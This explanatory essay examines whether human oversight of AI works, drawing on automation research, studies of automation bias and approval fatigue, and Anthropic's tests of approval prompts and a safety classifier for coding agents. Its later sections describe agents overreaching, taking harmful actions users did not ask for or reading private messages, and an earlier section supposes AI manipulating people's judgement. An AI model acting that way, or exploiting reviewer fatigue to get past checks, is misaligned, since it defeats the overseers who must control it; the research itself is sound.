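# Human Psychology and AI Risk: Do Safety and Governance Measures Assume People Who Do Not Exist?

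## What does it mean to say that AI safety overlooks human psychology?

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person monitors, approves, corrects or can stop an automated system. It is one of the most common safeguards in AI, but factories, power stations and cockpits relied on it long before AI did. People who monitor a plant that runs itself tend to stop paying attention, so a classic remedy is to make them log the readings, on the assumption that anyone who records a number must have looked at it. But *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so a log can be complete even though nobody has checked the plant.

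Critics of AI safety (the research and engineering that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) say that many of its safeguards resemble that log. A reviewer signs off a decision, a user approves an action, or a rater picks the better of two answers, and the designers count each of these as a check. Whether it is one depends on what the person does in the moment. The critics claim that developers and lawmakers assume people who are more attentive, independent and stable than those who will fill the role. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi direct this criticism at AI developers in a position paper, but the idea is older, and it combines several problems that can occur separately.

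### Four assumptions

The most familiar assumption is that overseers notice errors. A hospital that has a doctor sign off on an AI system's reading of a scan relies on the doctor to catch any mistakes. A company relies on an employee in the same way when it has them approve the actions of an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking many steps with tools, such as running commands or sending messages.

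Designers also assume that people still feel responsible for decisions they delegate. They expect a manager who hands a decision to a machine to treat the outcome as his own, and to be reluctant to have the machine do what he would refuse to do himself.

Another assumption is that people's approval shows what is good for them. This matters because developers train models on human feedback, adjusting them to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, the training rewards flattery.

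All of these depend on the assumption that users' beliefs and values stay stable under AI influence. A person can correct a system by his own standards only if the system has not changed them. A reviewer might catch every factual error for a year and still adopt opinions from the system he was reviewing.

### Some vocabulary

A human in the loop must approve each decision or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches while the system acts by itself and can step in. People use "over the loop" less consistently, but it usually means that a person sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews the results afterwards.

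Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less when it has so far been reliable. A driver who reads a "road closed" sign and follows the satnav anyway shows automation bias, while a driver who no longer looks at the signs shows complacency.

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Distrust can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators did worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a system does the work.

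### The hardest task and the least practice

Bainbridge was writing about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She criticized designers who see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and so automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't automate because nobody knew how to specify them, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

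Even a diligent operator can find it hard to take over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one swings back and forth around the target. This physical skill fades without use, so a long spell of monitoring can turn an experienced operator into an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people build it only by acting and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators, she noted, might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act quickly on an alarm doesn't have that time.

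When the operator takes over, something has probably also broken, so he needs more skill than usual, but automation has left him with less. This is the central irony of her paper. The problem was partly hidden in early automated plants because the people monitoring them had once run such plants by hand. She worried that the systems were "riding on their skills" and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

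She also drew on vigilance experiments, including Mackworth's of 1950, to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. The monitoring therefore has to be left to an alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. A worse problem is judging the computer's decisions, which she called "an impossible task". When a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check it as it goes and can only ask whether its decisions look acceptable. If the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see what the person should judge those decisions by.

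The half-hour figure probably shouldn't be applied to AI without new evidence, since someone who reviews AI-written code or letters has plenty to look at. The point about judgement carries over better, and the problem may even be worse with AI, because a legal memo has no equivalent of the target value that a plant engineer can show next to a reading.

The argument still holds in its own field. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited three domains in which technology plays a critical role and found that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It added a new irony from cloud computing, where cheap resources can lead to less dependable systems because developers bypass company procedures. The paper is a reflection based on case studies, so it shows that the pattern persists in some settings but doesn't measure how often it causes harm.

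All this could be misread, though, as a list of human defects. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors engineering, the discipline that fits systems to the people who run them, tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability to be removed through training, procedures, design and automation. It also argues that few of these remedies would work at all unless people adapted them as they went. Bainbridge had made a similar point about written procedures. They cannot cover every event, so plant operators are expected to fill the gaps, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. An overseer who did only what the designer foresaw would be of little use when the designer turned out to be wrong.

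### Should designers assume that humans are safe?

Bainbridge's operator loses skill and attention, but nobody doubts that he wants the plant not to blow up. In AI safety, the doubt extends to what people want. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the online forum LessWrong, set out this concern in two short posts of 13 and 16 December 2018, "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", which are now at the top of the forum's index page *Human-AI Safety*.

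Wei Dai argued that AI designers shouldn't simply assume that humans are safe, because many of the problems that researchers worry about in AI probably have counterparts in people. He called these human safety problems. He started from a common way of reasoning about safety, in which a human who is assumed to be safe trains a slightly more capable AI system. Designers show that the pair is still safe, then the pair trains a stronger system, and so on. As in a proof by induction, each step depends on the one before, so the whole argument depends on the first human being safe.

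Wei Dai's main example was distributional shift, in which a model trained in one environment behaves badly in an unfamiliar one. *Human safety problem*, an entry in the personal wiki Issawiki, gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and becomes dangerous in an office. For people, it suggests, the unfamiliar environment is the modern world as a whole, which differs from the one they evolved in. Wei Dai applied the idea to values. People formed their sense of right and wrong within a narrow range of situations, and an AI system could quickly take them out of that range, by giving them more power than their moral development can keep up with or by offering something like a much stronger form of social media addiction. It might do so even while trying to help, because a system that searches for whatever a person will like most, or find most convincing, may in effect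 be searching for inputs that make that person's judgement fail.

Others might do this on purpose, and he thought attackers would have the advantage. A manipulator only has to check whether the target now believes the claim, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

One of his remedies was to have an AI system answer, in the end, to idealised humans, for instance simulated people in a familiar and supportive setting, and to treat the wishes of actual people as evidence of what the idealised ones would want. (This is quite literally a safeguard built around people who do not exist. Wei Dai thought that running such simulations directly was impractical, hence the detour through real people.)

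Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of the field, replied in the comments. He agreed that the problems were real and neglected but disagreed about what to do. He found it hard to see how a safe system could avoid relying on people to say what good behaviour is, and he hoped that training could rid the supervisors of the worst problems. He also thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks. People's quick intuitions may well go badly wrong in strange situations, but people can also reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge, which should warn them that something is off. Wei Dai answered that intuition and reasoning do check each other but can also err in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what he already wants to believe. He expected the check to work much of the time against other people but to fail under stronger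 pressure. The two men disagreed about an empirical question, how well ordinary reasoning resists a very capable persuader, and neither had data on it.

Paul Christiano, whose own proposal uses human judgement to train progressively more capable AI systems, did not dispute that people behave badly on some inputs. He disagreed, mildly by his own account, about how urgent and tractable this problem was compared with others. He distinguished the people who train a system from those who use the finished product. He accepted that the problem needs solving for trainers, partly by preparing them better and partly by using them in ways that tolerate their failings, most of which will remain. A developer cannot replace users with carefully trained supervisors, but users might benefit from better knowledge of what corrupts people's values, AI systems that are good at helping them work out what they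 want, and changes to institutions and default settings.

These arguments are all by analogy. They give a reason to look for human failures but provide little evidence of how common those failures are. Wei Dai himself later asked for empirical work on how much of a problem this is.

### The case for experiments

Two months after the posts, OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, called for such work. It began with the company's plan for aligning AI systems, that is, getting them to reliably do what people want. OpenAI planned to ask people questions about their values, train models on the answers, and have AI systems do well according to those models. The plan's weak point is that people's answers can be unreliable. Their judgement of how wrong an action is can change if the question includes the word "morally", and they choose inconsistently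 between gambles when the task is complicated. OpenAI had methods that tried to get at the reasoning behind people's answers, but its researchers did not know how these would work with real people in realistic situations.

They proposed to find out with experiments that involved no AI. In the method known as debate, two AI systems argue and a human judges. If people also play the debaters, researchers can study the judge immediately, on any question, including those too subtle for the models of the day. Designing such studies takes a background in human cognition and careful experimentation, which most safety researchers lacked, so the company said it would hire social scientists.

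The proposal contains no results, and it assumes that lessons from human debaters will transfer to machines. A judge who copes well with two human debaters may not cope with a machine that is faster and knows more. Language models have since learned to argue fluently, which removes much of the reason for using people in place of machine debaters, though the reason for using human judges still holds.

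An experiment on one judge also doesn't show who will use the result or for what. An AI system that faithfully obeys its user will obey a user who wants help building something dangerous. Tools that let developers see inside a model make it safer to work with, but they also speed up development, possibly in the middle of a race. On this argument, the safety of any technical advance depends on the people and organisations it reaches. One can reply that in these cases alignment has succeeded and the world has gone wrong anyway, and that more obedient systems may still help on balance. That seems fair, but even if it is right, somebody has to study the people as well as the systems.

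### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that AI safety overlooks human psychology has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the four assumptions often fail, so nobody should count a person as a safeguard without testing how people behave in that role. The strong version is that the assumptions fail so badly that the safeguards are worthless.

Evidence for the weak claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 100 harmful errors and a reviewer catches 20. The weak claim is true of this reviewer, who performs poorly, but he still stops 20 errors. His work has no net benefit only if his presence changes what others do. For example, the company might count on him and release a system that makes 125 errors. At the same rate, he would catch 25 and 100 would get through, as many as if the company had released the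 original system with no reviewer. If the new system made more than 125 errors, having a reviewer would have made things worse. The strong claim therefore needs evidence either that people catch almost nothing, or that their presence makes others careless enough to cancel out what they catch.

The answer may also differ from one task to the next, as it did for Bainbridge. She thought people could keep the skill to take over a plant with regular practice, such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response with no human involved, whatever it cost. If engineers could not make the response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

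## Why do people miss the errors of a system that is usually right?

Someone who reviews an AI system's letters or scans has more to look at than Bainbridge's operators did, but she misses errors too, partly because checking a reliable system looks like a waste of time. Suppose the system gets 1 answer in 100 wrong and each check takes five minutes. Even if she catches every error, she spends more than eight hours on average to find each one. She has other work to do, so she shifts her attention to tasks where it is more often useful, and she gets no sign that this was a mistake until she misses an error.

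This is automation complacency, and it is quite reasonable from her position. But two other human tendencies make its effects worse. People find rare errors harder to spot than common ones, even when they look, and they shift their judgement towards an answer they have already seen.

### Omission and commission

A person makes an error of omission when a system fails to report a problem and they don't notice it either. For example, a radiologist might pass a scan as clear when the software has failed to mark a tumour. A person makes an error of commission when they follow a system's wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The radiologist might order a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow, even though nothing else on the scan justifies one.

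Someone can prevent errors of omission only by continuing to search for problems without being prompted. In an error of commission, the person is already looking at the wrong answer and often has the means to see that it is wrong. Most recent experiments on AI advice test errors of commission, because it is easy to show people a wrong answer and count how many accept it. These experiments are weaker evidence about omissions, which are the main worry when a person only watches a system and steps in if something looks wrong.

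### Rare errors and the threshold for an alarm

Signal detection theory separates two reasons a reviewer might miss an error. Each item she checks looks more or less suspicious to her. Faulty items look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Her threshold is the level of suspicion at which she raises the alarm. She can miss an error because her sensitivity is low and the error looks just like a correct item, or because her threshold is high and the error looks a little odd but not odd enough to act on.

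The best threshold depends on how common errors are. Call the likelihood ratio the number of times more probable her impression would be if the item were faulty than if it were correct. She should raise the alarm when this ratio is greater than

(correct items ÷ faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

When half the items are faulty and both mistakes cost the same, the right-hand side is 1. When 1 item in 100 is faulty it is 99, so she needs far stronger evidence before she speaks up. For a fairly good reviewer, with a d′ of 2 and normally distributed impressions, the formula gives these results:

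| Share of items that are faulty | Faulty items she catches | Correct items she flags by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

She can tell good from bad equally well in every row. In the last row, she makes the fewest mistakes overall by letting nine in ten errors through.

A miss may be much worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times worse, her best threshold at a 1% error rate drops back to its level in the first row, and she again catches 84% of the errors. In a batch of 1,000 items, she then flags about 8 of the 10 errors, but also about 157 items that were fine. An employer who wants this has to accept nearly 19 false alarms for each error caught, and many will instead ask her to stop delaying the work. If she gets the blame for delays while somebody else suffers from the misses, she has a strong reason to set her threshold higher than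 the employer's customers would like.

People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for targets in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did, partly because they gave up searching sooner. Complacency makes this worse, because a reviewer who has stopped reading cannot tell errors from correct outputs, however readily she flags problems.

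### When the answer comes first

People who see a proposed answer before they have formed their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise with a list marking each of its five answers right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, because the pupil had either four answers right and deserved an 8 or one right and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an algorithm had.

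A teacher could find the error just by counting, and one who left the grade alone would be 3 points off. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of about 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given the grade and about 1.6 if they thought an algorithm had. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger error under the AI label, comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points, while the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

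The teachers stuck too closely to the proposed grade whether it came from a colleague or the algorithm, and the AI label added a smaller effect in one direction only. The researchers attribute more than half of that added effect to teachers seeing the algorithm as capable and responsible. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers on average rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague. The study also does not test for complacency, because each teacher graded only one exercise and had no time to get used to good grades from the algorithm.

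The teachers had enough information to see that the grade was wrong. People given biased advice often do not, because a preference for one group shows only across many recommendations, each of which may look sensible by itself. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI systems, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. People who had no AI help, or help from an unbiased system, chose all groups at equal rates. Those with a biased system favoured the same group as the system up to 90% of the time. The trade press article *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) makes this finding sound more general than it is, because its headline omits "up to" and describes participants in a simulation as recruiters.

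In this study too, people's opinion of the advice was a poor predictor of how they used it. Under some conditions, biased recommendations swayed even participants who thought them poor or unimportant. A company that asks its reviewers whether they trust the system too much may therefore learn little, even if they answer sincerely.

Advice can also change whether people answer at all. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model they used would nearly always be wrong.

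In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication that used recorded wrong answers to rule out technical failures, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared unrequested, as it now often does in search engines, and the rates were 35% and 1%. Only one experiment measured confidence, which rose with AI from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when nothing was at stake.

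The share of correct answers also fell, from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, across the groups with no money at stake. Some people must have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for a confidently worded wrong one. If they had relied on the AI only for questions they couldn't answer, they would have given more wrong answers without losing correct ones.

### "Cognitive surrender" and a worked example

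In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about it, as when they use a calculator.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. One group worked alone. The other could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation.

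People who worked alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. They were also more confident than the people who worked alone, by about 12 points out of 100, even though roughly half the advice was wrong.

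These numbers give a rough estimate of how accurate an AI must be to help. If the AI is right a share *p* of the time, a person using it gets 31.5 + 39.5*p* per cent right. That is better than working alone once *p* passes about 36%, so even a rather bad AI would help on average. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the person scores 67%, which is 21 points better than working alone but 23 points worse than the AI alone.

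Most of this shortfall comes from people not consulting the AI, rather than from surrendering to it. Out of 100 questions, the AI gets 90 right, and on these the pair gives about 26 wrong answers. On the 10 that the AI gets wrong, the pair answers about 3 correctly. Participants opened the chat on only about 54% of trials, and most of the 26 errors come from the trials where they didn't. If participants who didn't ask did as well as people working alone, the pair should get about 71% right when the AI is right, which is almost exactly the experiment's result.

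A reviewer has to see the AI's answer, so the people who did consult the chatbot are a better model for her. At their rates, if she reviewed 100 answers with 10 errors, she would reject about 2 of the errors and about 7 of the correct answers. If she replaced the rejected answers with her own, getting the 2 right and the 7 wrong, about 85 answers would be correct, compared with 90 for the AI alone. But if her rejections only sent answers back for a second look, rechecking the 7 correct ones would take some time, and the 2 errors could be corrected. Much of her value as a safeguard therefore depends on what happens after she rejects an answer.

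All these projections assume that people would treat an AI that is right 90% of the time as they treated one that was right about half the time, which they probably wouldn't. A reviewer who rarely sees an error will raise her threshold for rejecting an answer, so she would reject fewer correct answers and catch even fewer wrong ones. Shaw and Nave did not test this.

### Counting the same evidence twice

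A reviewer can also go wrong when she and the system agree. Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient has a tumour, then sees a shadow on the scan and raises the odds to 4 to 1. The software also gives odds of 4 to 1. If the software used separate evidence, she can multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If it picked up the same shadow, its estimate adds nothing and she should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. Treating the two opinions as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect.

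*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper with funding from an MIT consortium, expresses this mathematically. It splits the effect of AI help into the value of the information the AI has that the person lacks, and the distortion from how the person combines the AI's information with their own. The more their information overlaps, the less the person can gain, and a large enough distortion can leave them worse off than without help. When a reviewer and a system look at the same material, their agreement is weak evidence that both are right, though it feels like confirmation.

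Working radiologists make this mistake too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information the AI lacked, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists treated the predictions as independent of their own information, but also gave the predictions too little weight. The researchers conclude that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to assign cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to both.

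Experts who discount a useful tool rely on it too little, not too much, and warning them against trusting AI might make the problem worse. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people in an online fact-checking experiment also gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so it seems that people can undervalue an AI's judgement and still leave the work to it.

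### Aversion, appreciation and incentives

People can trust algorithms too little or too much. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake avoid it afterwards, even if it does better than a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found algorithm appreciation, a tendency to prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human one. The two findings are compatible because aversion depends on seeing errors. A system that is usually right makes few errors, and people who miss those see nothing to put them off.

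People's knowledge of a system's accuracy also matters. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on spotting lies in game-show transcripts, people with a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have done alone. Their performance recovered once they learned how accurate the adviser was. They had expected too much of it, which is easier to correct than an inability to judge.

Rewards and feedback can also help. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without rewards or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92% of the time compared with 88%. This suggests they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, which signal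 detection theory calls sensitivity, because greater suspicion alone would have led them to reject more of the correct advice too.

That is probably the most encouraging result in this literature, although people still followed the wrong advice more than half the time. It is also hard to reproduce at work, because immediate feedback requires someone who already knows the right answer, and a company with such a person for every decision would not need a reviewer.

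Paying people without giving them feedback helped less. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, people asked for AI advice less often and got more answers right. In the experiment where the advice appeared automatically, the share of correct answers rose from 7% to 14%, still only about half the share people got right without AI. These stakes were small. A doctor who might lose her licence has much more at stake, but many workers have less. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers skipped checking AI content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

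The broadest evidence on how people and AI perform together is a meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners, with a standardised difference of −0.23, which is usually considered small. Combinations fell short of the better partner on decision-making tasks and did relatively better on content-creation tasks. They also tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person and to underperform it when that was the AI, as in the worked example above.

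The experiments in that review date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they don't cover current systems. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for a more demanding task, assessing whether quantitative social science research could be reproduced. Teams assisted by AI did no better than human-only teams, and teams led by AI did worse than teams assisted by AI.

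Average accuracy doesn't show whether an overseer is worth having, because it counts every mistake equally, while an overseer is usually there to stop the few that would do serious harm. A reviewer who lowers the average by objecting to harmless answers could still be worth having if she catches one disaster. Nor would the average reveal that a reviewer had fixed typing errors but approved an answer that led to disaster.

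### From film trivia to real work

The most striking numbers come from tasks that researchers chose or rigged so that the AI would fail. They had good reason to do this, because when an AI is usually right, following it is usually sensible, and an experimenter can't easily tell good judgement from blind trust. But results from such tasks can't show how often people get wrong answers from an AI in the first place, only what they do with them. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on newer models, all the models failed the hardest question but often got the others right. The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore doesn't measure how much a good assistant harms its users.

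Some features of real work should make errors easier to catch than in these tasks. Professionals know their field, may answer for their mistakes and can look things up. But the teachers knew their field and had the marked answers in front of them, and they still corrected the grade only about halfway. Other features should make errors harder to catch, because errors at work are rarer, the working day is longer, and people are often in a hurry. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong overrode it and found the right answer about 20% of the time. With 30 seconds per puzzle, that fell to 6%.

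Seeing a wrong answer on the screen often seems to make a reviewer less likely to reach the right one. The size of this effect depends on the task and on what the reviewer stands to lose, so figures from puzzles shouldn't be used to predict how many errors a hospital or a bank will miss. To find that out, researchers would have to let people work with a mostly reliable system for weeks, plant a few serious errors among thousands of good answers, and count how many they catch.

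## Does asking for human approval keep AI agents in check?

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and runs software, often on the user's own computer. The user starts it in a project folder and describes a task. A language model then chooses one action after another, such as reading a file, changing it or running a command, and a separate program carries them out and returns the results to the model. Before some actions, the program asks the user to allow or refuse them. Wang, Li and Tian found such requests in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

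An approval prompt usually shows the user the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to replace one word with another in a file. Codex asks to run a line of shell script that checks that the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches for both words. The user can answer yes, and can also tell Codex not to ask again about commands of that type. A developer fluent in shell script can follow this line in a few seconds. But if a command only runs another script, the prompt doesn't show what that script does, so she has to open it to judge the command.

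Unlike the teachers and puzzle-solvers of the previous section, who had the whole problem in front of them, a developer sees one step at a time, and a session may have hundreds. Wang and colleagues say that a single task, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can produce dozens of prompts. Each prompt also interrupts work the developer wants finished. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to go faster. So besides automation bias there is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers one permission request after another.

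### Anthropic's figures

The largest test of how people answer these prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode a classifier, an automated check that uses a language model, blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and allows the rest without a prompt. In October Anthropic said it would extend the change to most Claude apps. It published its evidence for the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

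Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts. (Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.) But when the agent showed users a plan of the whole task before starting, they rejected it 39% of the time.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work in an environment built for the test. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

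Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, and people stopped 6 that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

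That drop is what approval fatigue predicts, but it may have other causes too. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. People who click through prompts without reading them may reach the fiftieth sooner than people who read each one, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the test compares different people at different stages rather than following the same people as they tire.

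The 13.6% could be too low or too high for ordinary users. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than ordinary users would. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which makes most people more careful. Neither effect seems likely to close the 75-point gap.

More importantly, Anthropic was justifying a product change, and it has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. The classifier's score also depends on which commands it judges. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Anthropic conceded at the time that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

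Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

### A thousand requests

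The 97% approval rate is the least informative of these figures because it doesn't show whether reviewers refused the harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful (I made up this share, and the real one may well be lower). A perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10, for an approval rate of 99%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 30 requests, which could include all the harmful ones or none of them.

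To find out how much harm gets through, we need the catch rate. With Anthropic's figures, the averages are:

| Who decides | Catch rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, early in a session | 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| People, all sessions | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| People, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Classifier | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |

The classifier would probably also approve more requests than people do. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which here would be about 4 out of 990. With the 9 harmful requests it stops, it would refuse about 13 in total and approve almost 99%. It would therefore look less careful than people if judged only by approval rate.

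Auto mode would still let some harm through, because it missed 11% of dangerous commands. If its misses are independent, the chance that it stops all 10 harmful requests is 0.89 to the tenth power, or about 31%. The software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps was never going to produce safe behaviour, but he also pointed to the 11% miss rate. That rate may be good when the damage can be repaired, but it is poor when a single miss can destroy a company's data.

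The same caution applies to the comparison between prompts and plans. Users rejected 39% of plans, which shows that they read some of what an agent shows them and are willing to say no, but not that they would catch a dangerous plan more often than a dangerous command. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, and plans probably need changing far more often than single commands do. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. That fits the figures, but it has more to do with getting good work than with preventing harm.

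### When bad requests are common

In independent experiments, people did better than Anthropic's testers, though the conditions made the task easier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People shown a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. People shown the fullest of the four displays, which added the user's original instructions and the history of the task, approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests and 85.8% of the harmless ones.

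A rough signal detection estimate suggests that people with the fullest display were better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Their sensitivity (d′), calculated from approval rates, was about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for people with the conventional prompt. They may also have become more suspicious, since they refused more requests of both kinds. The exact numbers don't deserve much weight, because only 20 people saw each display and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

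Even with the conventional prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, about three times the rate in Anthropic's test. One likely reason is that people miss things more often when they are rare. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. The requests also differed between the two studies, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

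In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tried to spare people approval prompts by letting them decide in advance what to allow. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 overreached, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages without being asked.

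One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that overreached. The third group first wrote rules telling the assistant whether to go ahead, ask, or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

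When people saw every action, they approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. With automated review, they approved 46.1%. People with rules did worst, approving 66.8% of the overreaching actions the assistant brought to them.

Most of the participants hadn't really decided anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant asked them later, and they said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 by hand. Every attempt to read private information in the simulated day was an overreach, and a rule of "never" would have stopped them all without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

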